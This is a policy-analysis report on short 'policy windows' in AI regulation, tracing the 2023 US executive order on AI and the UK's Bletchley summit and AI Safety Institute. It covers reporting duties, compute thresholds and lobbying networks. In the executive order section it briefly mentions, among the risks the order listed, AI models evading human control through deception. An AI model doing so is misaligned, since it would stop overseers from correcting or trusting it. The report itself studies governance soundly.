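# Short policy windows in AI regulation: eight case histories, 2023 to 2026

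## What a policy window is and how to judge who used one

A policy window is a limited period in which a decision on an issue becomes possible that was not possible before and may not be after. The political scientist John Kingdon developed the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a book about why the US federal government acts on some problems and leaves others alone. It suits the recent history of AI regulation. Between October 2023 and June 2026, governments and legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union settled a series of AI questions within weeks or months. Eight of these episodes are the subject here:

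- the US executive orders of October 2023 and June 2026
- the British AI summit and testing institute of 2023
- the last month of negotiation on the EU's AI Act in 2023
- the amendment of that Act in 2026
- a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024
- the laws that California and New York adopted after the veto
- an attempt in Congress in 2025 to block state AI laws through the budget bill

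In each case, some people got what they wanted and others did not. How much of the difference came from moving fast once the window was open, and how much from work done long before?

### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon thought that Washington did not follow the common-sense sequence in which a government notices a problem, its officials work out the options, and politicians pick the best one. According to the political scientist Mucciaroni, Kingdon's evidence was interviews with more than 240 participants in federal policy-making, mainly in transport and health.

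Kingdon described three streams of activity that run side by side. In the problem stream, attention shifts from one problem to the next, and officials take only a few seriously at any time. In the policy stream, researchers, legislative staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts work on proposals, often with no particular problem in view. In the politics stream, elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised interests change what decision makers are willing to adopt. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe the window as the short time when the three streams line up, so that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and policymakers have both motive and opportunity to choose it. They add that most windows close before anyone has used them.

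In Kingdon's theory, the streams have to be joined by a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that invests time, money or reputation in getting a particular proposal adopted. This may be a politician, an official, a lobbyist or a private citizen. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues) lists what such people need in order to succeed: a persuasive story about the problem, a moment when policymakers will listen, and a solution that exists before they draw attention to the problem. The ready solution is the most important of these in Kingdon's theory. Attention can shift in a day, but a workable law takes much longer to write, so anyone who starts drafting when the window opens will probably finish after it has shut.

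Kingdon called the slow part "softening up". Specialists circulate papers, give testimony and introduce bills that fail, then amend them and try again, until the idea no longer seems strange to the people who will have to accept it. In passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, Kingdon compares ideas to molecules in a primeval soup, where most fade and a few combine and last, and says the process "often does take years". The ideas that survive tend to meet five conditions: they would work technically, they fit the specialists' values, their cost is tolerable, the public would put up with them, and elected politicians have some reason to be receptive. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes a policy analyst Kingdon interviewed, who compared advocates to surfers who have to be out on the water and ready to paddle before the big wave comes.

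### Predictable and unpredictable windows

Some windows open on schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, a budget falls due, or an election brings in a new government. Others open because of a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on decision makers' agenda. One of Kingdon's examples was an airliner crash. Petridou and colleagues use a stricter definition by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, which also requires that the event does harm or points to greater harm to come, that the harm falls on a definable place or community, and that policymakers and the public learn of the event at practically the same time. They point out that nobody can know in advance whether an event will put a problem on the agenda. That makes it tempting to choose the focusing event afterwards, from the many things that happened shortly before a law passed.

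Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, derived four types of window from Kingdon's book. Routine political windows follow from fixed procedures. Discretionary political windows depend on an individual politician's choices. Random problem windows follow a crisis or accident. In a spillover problem window, a related issue gets drawn into a window that is already open. Something similar often happens in Congress, where legislators can attach a proposal to another bill in progress, ideally a must-pass bill, which they consider too important to let fail.

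Howlett also tested whether policy windows open in regular cycles. He counted how often six issues, among them acid rain, nuclear power and capital punishment, came up in the Canadian parliament between 1977 and 1992, and used spectral analysis, a technique that picks out regular cycles in a series of numbers. If windows opened at random, the counts should have shown no clear cycles. All six series showed fairly strong ones; mentions of acid rain, for instance, followed annual and half-yearly cycles. Debating an issue is very different from deciding on it, and the parliamentary calendar probably puts some rhythm into any count of speeches. Still, the result agrees with Kingdon's view that much of the opening and closing follows a timetable. Scheduled windows are easier to prepare for, because an advocate can get a text ready for a known date but can prepare for an accident only in general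 terms.

### Objections to the framework

Kingdon's scheme is perhaps too easy to use. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an old complaint that researchers use the same terms without agreeing on their definitions. In *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, Cairney and Jones (2016) read 41 articles, most of them from a specialist's list of good examples, and found that only a small number engaged seriously with wider theory. They blame a low barrier to entry, since a researcher can write a publishable case study after reading one book, or a couple of its chapters. With terms this loose, a writer can describe almost any law that passed as the result of somebody using a window.

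In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object that Kingdon never made clear who acts in each stream. They distinguish the experts who define a problem, the people who promote a particular policy tool, and the coalitions that fight for adoption. If they are right, the person who brings the streams together at the end tends to get credit that belongs partly to others.

The softening-up claim has serious opponents too. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory of "punctuated equilibrium" describes long stability broken by sudden change, accept much of Kingdon's account but think a surge of attention can sometimes carry a radical proposal through without years of preparation. Cairney and Jones explain that this should happen mostly where there is little commitment to existing policy. AI looks like a good candidate because it is new and has few established policies to defend.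 If Kingdon is right, the texts that won should be old when the window opens, but if Baumgartner and Jones are right, at least some should be only weeks old.

An older policy proposal is not necessarily a good one. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists the consequences of managing an agenda badly, including policy windows that close before viable solutions have enough evidence.

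### What the framework has shown about AI policy

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) applied Kingdon's framework to 63 documents from 2016 to 2020, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US government had listed as key to its AI strategy. Schiff coded more than 4,100 paragraphs for problems, solutions and focusing events, and sorted these into "traditional" (such as economic growth, military competition and technical progress) and "transformative" (such as social harm and unfairness). Problems and solutions that fell between the two went into a "hybrid" group.

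Of the 63 documents, 40 mentioned at least one traditional focusing event and only ten mentioned a transformative one. Nearly 96% of all the focusing events mentioned were traditional. The documents included very few of the wrongful arrests, cases of biased facial recognition and self-driving car crashes that the press had covered. Ethics appeared as a general theme in 57 documents but was the leading theme in only 12, while innovation was the leading theme in 40. Four traditional solutions made up 53% of all the solutions coded: cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and workforce training.

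Schiff's tentative explanation, based on Kingdon's conditions, is that many ethical proposals either went further than officials would accept or were not technically ready. In 2019, for example, the Commerce Department and its standards institute wrote that people agreed AI standards should take ethics into account, but that it was unclear how. In Kingdon's terms, the issue had attention, but no proposal had been softened up.

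Schiff did all the coding for the study alone, so there is no measure of whether a second reader would have agreed. The documents come mainly from the executive branch and leave out most of what happens in hearings, private meetings and lobbying, where one would look for entrepreneurs. The study is therefore better evidence of which ideas were in circulation by 2020 than of who put them there. The 16 solutions Schiff coded included risk assessment, monitoring and reporting, and technical standards, but not a legal limit tied to the size of a model.

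In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey for *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), and 129 offices in 44 states responded. The response rate was about 2%, so the percentages are rough. About 65% of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The researchers also traced four state laws from 2019 to 2022, and concluded that windows for cooperation between the parties narrowed as AI became attached to subjects they already fought over and as proposals grew stricter. This suggests that a mild version of a measure can pass through a window that is too narrow for a stronger one.

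### Frontier models and compute thresholds

Several of the later laws apply to a model depending on its size. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Because newer models keep surpassing older ones, a law cannot simply name the models it covers. Legislators have often used a compute threshold instead, which is a legal cut-off set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

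For a language model, engineers estimate that number by multiplying the parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens takes roughly

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

A law with a cut-off at 10²⁵ training operations would cover some models that a law with a cut-off at 10²⁶ would not. This kind of cut-off is attractive because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, and no official has to judge what the model can do. But the amount of computation used in training only loosely tracks ability. As training methods improve, a newer model below the cut-off can match an older one above it.

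### Dating the window and the work before it

Howlett and Goetz (2014) noted in *Introduction*, an article on time in government, that political scientists constantly refer to timing and speed but have rarely studied them systematically. Comparing preparation with speed therefore requires fixed rules, and this report uses the same ones for all eight cases.

A window opens on the date of the public event that made the decision possible. For a scheduled window, that event is the start of the formal stage or the announcement of the deadline. For an unscheduled window, it is the focusing event, but only if a decision maker's own words or actions connect the decision to it. The window closes with the signature, veto, final vote or political agreement. Some windows close without a decision because, for example, the crisis passes, a key person leaves or no single proposal emerges (Commons Library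 summary of Kingdon). Their closing date is the day the measure lapsed or its sponsors withdrew it.

Lead time is how long the text, people and relationships behind a policy were in place before the window opened. For the text, it runs from the earliest traceable public version containing the provision that later mattered, so a speech in favour of safe AI does not count as an early version of a reporting law. For the people, it runs from when they began work on the subject, as shown by a publication, a job or testimony. For relationships, it runs from when they gained access to the decision maker through a meeting, an appointment or a post in the office. All three figures are minimums, because private drafts usually come before public ones and earlier meetings may well have gone unrecorded.

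Reaction time runs from the opening to an actor's first concrete step, such as a draft, an amendment or a campaign.

Long lead times among the winning proposals would prove little by themselves, because many well-prepared proposals fail and their histories are rarely written. A useful comparison across the cases also requires establishing, as far as the record allows, when work began on the losing proposals in each case.

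### Testing who changed the result

Influence is harder to establish than dates. Three kinds of evidence count: a change in the text that matches what an actor had asked for, a decision maker's testimony about why the change happened, and a plausible account of what would have happened otherwise. Each is weak alone, because several groups may have asked for the same words, politicians have reasons to credit allies and leave out lobbyists, and an account of what would have happened is always partly guesswork.

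A 2019 Idaho law shows how much this kind of evidence can establish. The bill covered software that courts use to assess defendants before trial, and it originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. Jacobson and her co-authors recount that opponents at the committee hearing disputed that racial bias was a real problem. The director of the American Bail Coalition, who supported the bill, urged members to keep the transparency rule if they kept nothing else. The sponsor closed by calling transparency the minimum. After a narrow committee vote, legislators removed the bias requirement, kept public access to the data, and passed the bill unanimously. The final text matches the director's request, and the sponsor's closing remark also suggests the coalition had some influence. The narrow vote makes it plausible that the original version would have struggled. But pressure from opponents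 would also explain the amendment, as would practical doubts about whether anyone could certify a tool as unbiased. The evidence supports saying that the coalition helped shape the compromise, but not that it won the amendment.

Actors' own claims of credit are weaker evidence than any of this. Advocacy groups, trade associations and lobbyists have donors, members and clients to satisfy, so they announce the amendments they won and say little about those they lost. Even an honest participant sees only part of a negotiation and may not know who else was pressing for the same change. Mukherjee and Howlett quote other researchers as saying that "no entrepreneur alone will ever be enough to cause policy reform". A claim of credit is useful mainly as a lead, because it gives a date and a demand to check against the text.

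### The rules applied to an invented bill

Suppose that a state passes a law requiring AI developers to report serious accidents. The events run as follows:

- May 2021: a lawyer at a policy institute publishes a first article on accident reporting.
- 12 January 2024: the institute posts a model law with a 72-hour reporting deadline.
- September 2024: the chair of the senate technology committee appoints the lawyer to an advisory panel.
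- 3 March 2025: an AI scheduling system fails in hospitals across the state. Two days later the chair cites the failure and promises a bill before the session ends on 30 May.
- 12 March: the institute sends the chair an adapted draft.
- 17 March: the hospitals ask for 15 days instead of 72 hours.
- 24 March: a trade association makes the same request. It has no text and no background in AI, but its lobbyist has known the chair since 2016.
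- 6 May: the committee adopts the 15-day deadline.
- 30 May: the governor signs.

The institute has a strong claim to have used the window. The law repeats its wording, the chair says in debate that the draft came from the lawyer, and when twelve weeks of the session were left, no other draft existed. Without that draft, the legislature might well have ordered a study. In June the trade association tells its members that it secured the longer deadline. The text matches the association's letter, but the chair never mentions the letter, and the hospitals had asked for a longer deadline first. The association may have helped, but nothing in the record shows that its help was needed.

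Every case ends with a short record in the same form. For the invented bill it would read:

| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 3 March 2025 (hospital failure) |
| Closed | 30 May 2025 (signature), after 88 days |
| Lead times, institute | Text: thirteen and a half months; people: three years ten months; relationship: six months |
| Lead times, trade association | Text: none; people: none; relationship: about nine years |
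| Reaction times | Institute: 9 days; hospitals: 14 days; trade association: 21 days |
| Who changed the result | Institute: the reporting duty (strong evidence). Hospitals, perhaps with the trade association: the 15-day deadline (moderate evidence) |
| What survives today | The reporting duty, with the 15-day deadline |

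## The United States executive order on AI of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave instructions on AI to more than fifty federal agencies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) saw the 63-page order as a move beyond voluntary industry governance. Most of it told officials to write guidance, recruit specialists and study risks, but one provision required companies to tell the government about very large training runs. That provision relies on a specific number and a specific statute, so one can search for earlier texts that contain them.

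### From ChatGPT's release to the signature

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the month before the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The Blueprint set out five non-binding principles, including protection from discrimination by algorithms and access to a human alternative. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST had circulated a first draft in March 2022.

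Congress was also taking advice. A Senate hearing on 8 March had three witnesses (U.S. Senate, 2023): Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology; Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint; and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND.

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House. Twelve days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. He was testifying at the first of six "Oversight of AI" hearings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed about 15 hours of recordings of these hearings. Leach found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and argues that their accounts of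 AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even un-American. Only three of the six hearings took place before the order, so the study is only partly relevant to it.

The White House began by seeking voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 21 July, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments. Among other things, they promised to test new models for dangerous abilities before release, with outside experts taking part, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves), and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. At a U.S. Senate hearing four days later, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, praised the commitments but agreed with a witness that they were unspecific and unenforceable.

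A law would have solved that problem, but Congress was not close to passing one. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was holding closed-door "AI forums" to inform colleagues, and members had introduced bills. New America's *What Should U.S. Policymakers Know about the AI Act (So Far)?* (2023) called the order the most decisive step the country had taken on AI.

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the work inside the White House under the chief of staff, Jeff Zients. Ben Buchanan, the special adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the science office, were closely involved. Zients, quoted in EP&T's *Biden issues executive order on artificial intelligence safeguards, transparency* (2023), recalled Biden's instruction: "We can't move at a normal government pace." Biden and Barack Obama had discussed AI in June, and according to Good Morning America, Obama then spoke to company heads,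 campaigners and academics to inform the administration's approach. Obama passed suggestions to Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, according to an NBC report cited by The Blaze.

Biden's cabinet and science advisory council each discussed AI at two meetings before the order was drafted. On 26 October, Biden reviewed the final text with aides. The meeting was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70, according to Fortune (2023). He signed the order four days later, two days before the British AI summit at Bletchley Park.

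The opening of this window is hard to date. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious focusing event, but it did no sudden harm, and according to Reed's account to the press, carried by PBS, Biden was alarmed by fake images and by software that clones a voice from three seconds of speech. In Howlett's classification, this was a discretionary political window. The meeting of 4 May is a more defensible opening, because there the White House publicly took up the question with the companies it would later regulate. Counting from that meeting, the window lasted 179 days. Counting from ChatGPT's release would make it 334 days and would also change how much of the preparation came before the window opened.

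### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch, and it must cite the authority behind it (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*, 2026). It needs no vote in Congress, so only the president can block it before it is signed. This is a large part of why Biden could act while the bills were stalled.

The same feature limits what an order can achieve. It cannot appropriate money or make new law, and the next president can cancel it by signing another order. The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), also excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of an "agency". It only "encouraged" them to assess the risks of AI in critical infrastructure.

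A president needs authority from an existing statute to impose duties on private companies, and Biden's staff used two statutes. They relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require reports from AI developers. They used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for a planned rule that would require cloud providers to report foreign customers training large models.

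### The duty to report large training runs

Section 4.2 of the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious security risk. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

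A company had to report three kinds of information on an ongoing basis:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from attack
- who held the model's weights, and what security surrounded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm

The definition would have been hard to apply by itself, so the order set a temporary compute threshold until Commerce worked out its own technical conditions. Reports were due for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of large computing clusters had to report those as well, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would need

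10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days,

to reach the model threshold. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic.

The order did not require permission to train or release anything, and its computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations probably covered no existing model when Biden signed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, calls the order the first working example of such a threshold and puts 10²⁶ at roughly five times the computation used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, put the gap at about a hundredfold, which does not fit the usual estimates of GPT-4's training. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) associated 10²⁶ with training runs costing about $100 million, and thought very few American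 companies had spent that much on one.

Using the Defense Production Act in this way was contentious. In an opening statement at a U.S. House hearing, a critic of the order objected that the Act exists to secure critical goods in a war or national emergency, that the country was not at war, and that AI was not a temporary emergency. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, also stressed the law's Cold War origin. The Foundation for American Innovation considered the use controversial but warranted, because models of this kind could threaten national security. A narrower defence is that one section of the Act lets the government collect information from industry, a power Commerce has long used to survey defence suppliers. A demand for reports fits that power much better than a licensing system would. The order's opponents did not get a court ruling on the question before the order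 lapsed.

### Where the number and the legal basis came from

Both main elements of the duty appear in earlier public texts, but the earliest are surprisingly recent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony given to a Senate armed services subcommittee on 19 April 2023, Matheny (2023) recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order did something very close to this six months later. Matheny suggested cut-offs of more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, 10²⁷ "bit operations" for a training run and 100 billion parameters for a model.

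The second figure is hard to compare with the order's because it is in bit operations. US export rules for chips at the time multiplied the number of operations by the number of bits in each. If Matheny counted the same way, 10²⁷ bit operations would be about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations at 16-bit precision, or 1.25 × 10²⁶ at 8-bit, and his figure would be within a factor of two of the order's.

In July 2023, an appendix to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper whose many contributors included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave the order's exact figure, 10²⁶ operations, as an example of a simple cut-off for models that might be dangerous. The paper pointed out that a fixed number would need to fall as training methods improved, and that someone could take an openly released model that was below the cut-off and train it further.

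On 19 September Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, presented the same figure to another Senate subcommittee. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) described it as several times larger than any system yet made. Alstott used the figure as a threshold for security requirements, and separately asked for reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips.

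Matheny's proposal and the order both used the same statute to require reports on the same objects, which is good evidence that the proposal influenced the order's legal basis. The 10²⁶ threshold is weaker evidence of anyone's influence. Several groups were using that number by the autumn, and two people could easily have independently chosen a round power of ten slightly above the training compute of the largest existing model.

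The reporting duty was absent from the federal documents up to 2020 that Schiff coded, so the idea had little history in government. Its first traceable public text appeared 140 days after ChatGPT's release and 15 days before the May meeting. This timing fits Baumgartner and Jones's view at least as well as Kingdon's account of a long softening up. But the people who wrote the text had been working on AI policy for years, and some had recently worked at the White House.

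The threshold had critics from the start. In KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face said that people had adopted the measure in good faith, but that it was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, replied in the same report that regulators should be nimble, but that some of the opposition was an attempt to avoid any regulation.

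### RAND, the fellowships and the dispute over funding

RAND is a nonprofit that does much of its research for the US government. Before he took over RAND, Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and then held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. Alstott had worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council.

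The fullest accusation is in a September 2024 letter from Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanding that Matheny explain RAND's part in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND helped with the drafting. Citing the news outlet Politico, he wrote that RAND's senior information scientist and other staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duty. He also included the response of a RAND spokesperson, who described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan and treats AI safety policy as a plan to censor speech, and its account of Politico's reporting is second-hand. Still, neither side denied that RAND had contributed, though they disagreed about how much.

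Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six" recommendations in Alstott's testimony. The topics largely match, but the order was milder on the points that would have cost companies most. Alstott wanted developers of the largest models to maintain security procedures, while the order only made them report whatever procedures they had. He wanted independent assessments that could lead to an unsafe model being held back, much as the aviation authority reviews rocket launches, but the order called for the companies' own test results. He also recommended identity checks on customers doing very large computations, which the order reduced to a planned rule about foreign customers. If RAND's drafts were as ambitious as the testimony, somebody in the administration cut them back, perhaps because the Defense Production Act would not have authorized stronger requirements.

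The dispute is also about money. According to Cruz's letter, RAND received $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also supported the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places AI specialists as fellows in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND. Matheny was on Horizon's board. Cruz also wrote that Matheny was one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, although Anthropic says he left it in December 2023.

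Citing documents obtained under freedom of information law, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while in the White House, brought Buchanan in from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university. But CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which had given it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

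Cruz concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy from inside the government to hold back competitors. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed the law and the ethics requirements and had taken direction only from Biden and senior aides. He also pointed out that President Donald Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. RAND's published testimony carries a standing notice that the organisation screens projects for conflicts of interest and discloses its funders. The Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them, so such ties do not prove that anyone took instructions.

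There is good evidence that this network had access, but almost none that its donors chose the text. The charge about competition also fits the reporting duty badly, because the duty applied only to the few companies able to spend about $100 million on a training run, potentially including Anthropic. Perhaps more troubling is that a single funder had supported the institute that trained White House staff, the think tank that sent them text and a programme that supplied fellows to agencies, while people with other views of AI had nothing comparable in place when the window opened. That funder was not the only one with such an arrangement. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, had already drawn attention to Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which had indirectly paid the salary of an official in the White House science office.

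RAND's reported influence also covers only part of the order. The passages on civil rights cite the Blueprint as an earlier step, and the instructions to NIST and critical infrastructure operators build on the Risk Management Framework.

### Revocation and what outlived the order

Agencies moved quickly after Biden signed the order. Lawfare noted its aggressive timetable and the White House's announcement in early 2024 that agencies had met every 90-day deadline. Commerce did not propose the permanent reporting rule until September 2024, and had not finalized it when Biden left office.

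Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to the White House and 448 days after Biden signed it. In a second order three days later, he told officials to review everything done under Biden's order and suspend whatever conflicted with the new policy. O'Brien and Parvini (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, reported that agencies had largely finished the studies Biden ordered, and that the reporting duty was one major piece still in force. That duty, the part of the order that had bound companies, therefore ended immediately when Trump revoked the order.

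Other parts lasted. Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute at NIST in the days after the signing, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Chief AI Officers Council, which coordinates AI use across federal agencies, also continued, though Desouza (2026) finds that its purpose has shifted towards faster adoption. The threshold has spread the furthest. California legislators used it in a bill in February 2024, and by July 2025 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) was describing 10²⁶ operations as a standard trigger for extra scrutiny. The federal government addressed the testing of frontier models again in June 2026, through another executive order.

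| | |
|---|---|
| Opened | 4 May 2023 (White House meeting with company heads); 30 November 2022 if counted from ChatGPT |
| Closed | 30 October 2023 (signature), after 179 days |
| Lead times, RAND | Text: 15 days for the reporting duty, none for the 10²⁶ figure; people: about four years; relationship: two years two months |
| Lead times, earlier federal texts | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: seven months; NIST framework: over 13 months from first draft |
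| Reaction times | OpenAI: 12 days (licensing proposal); seven companies: 78 days (voluntary commitments); RAND: unknown, as its drafts have no public date |
| Who changed the result | RAND: the reporting duty and its legal basis (moderate to strong evidence); the 10²⁶ figure (weak evidence, several possible sources). Authors of the Blueprint and the NIST framework: civil rights and standards provisions (strong evidence) |
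| What survives today | The 10²⁶ threshold in state law, the institute at NIST, the Chief AI Officers Council; the federal reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025 |

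## The United Kingdom's AI summit and testing institute, 2023

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI. As the summit closed the next day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. His government had organised both since the spring, and in June its technology department still employed only one specialist in frontier models.

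### From AI adoption to AI safety

The government first announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, in an update of its security and foreign policy strategy. On 24 April it gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million. The purpose was then largely economic. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots in public services within six months. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, promised to prioritise safety, but mainly to win the trust that wide adoption would require.

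On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to the fullest account of the meeting, TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised the visitors by turning from economic opportunities to the risks. He invited them to a summit in the autumn, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. Two people with knowledge of the meeting also told TIME that Sunak asked why the three had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement became public about a week later, so either Sunak and his visitors discussed it before publication or the sources have merged two conversations.

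The government announced the summit on 7 June. Five days later, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give "early or priority access" to their models. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the UK government described safety research for the summit as a key focus of the coming months. Hogarth's own call for recruits, reproduced in the online forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, mentioned "£100m to spend on AI safety". In eight weeks, the fund's purpose had largely shifted from adopting AI to studying its dangers.

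| Date | Step | Budget | AI research staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Government funds the taskforce | £100 million | One |
| 18 June 2023 | Hogarth becomes chair | Unchanged | One, with three years' experience |
| 7 September 2023 | New name, Frontier AI Taskforce | Unchanged | Over 50 years' combined experience |
| 30 October 2023 | Second progress report | Unchanged | 150 years' combined experience |
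| 2 November 2023 | Launch of the AI Safety Institute | The 2024–25 amount every year to 2030, if still needed | Taskforce team transfers |
| 5 February 2024 | Testing before release has begun | Unchanged | 23 researchers, 168 years' combined experience |
| 20 May 2024 | First published test results | Unchanged | Over 30 researchers |

The window is best dated from the April funding, because it created a body with money, direct access to the prime minister and no settled programme. In Howlett's terms, the window was political and discretionary, because no accident or statutory deadline forced Sunak to act. The summit then gave everyone a date to work towards.

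### Who persuaded the prime minister

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to the May meeting. Sunak recalled the three executives telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace "surprising even to them". But the taskforce already had its money by then, so the executives can at most have changed its direction, which fits the order of the announcements. Sunak, however, raised the risks himself, which suggests that someone had briefed him beforehand.

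Three advisers are the most likely candidates. Matt Clifford, an investor who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies. TIME credits him with helping to design the taskforce in the spring, and the April announcement confirms that he was advising Sunak and Donelan on it. Nitarshan Rajkumar, Donelan's adviser, was the department's only AI researcher. According to Hogarth, he had paused a PhD to join in April, although UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) implies that he had been advising the government since 2022. Henry de Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street. His official biography, the UK government's *Henry De Zoete*, credits him with leading the work on both the institute and the summit. Biographies tend to give their subjects generous credit, and all three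 men probably deserve a share of it.

Sunak's advisers already had an organisational model in the Vaccine Taskforce, which the government had set up in 2020 under an outside expert with authority to make decisions quickly. They copied that arrangement, but they do not seem to have had a finished plan for a testing institute. The April announcement did not mention testing models before release, an idea that first appeared in the government's announcements in June.

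Hogarth had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, and in April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like" AI. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. He told The New York Times that he sold his stake after joining the government, and that it was an expensive choice. The company's value has since risen from about $4 billion to a possible $900 billion.

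### Why the government could move so fast

The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers needed no new law to turn it into an institute. They did so by publishing a policy paper. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. A body that could demand access to models or block their release would have needed an Act of Parliament, so by leaving out those powers the government avoided nearly every veto point.

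Sunak supported the taskforce in practical ways. Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the technology secretary. Sunak also gave up one of his senior officials, Ollie Ilott, who had run the prime minister's domestic private office and became the taskforce's director.

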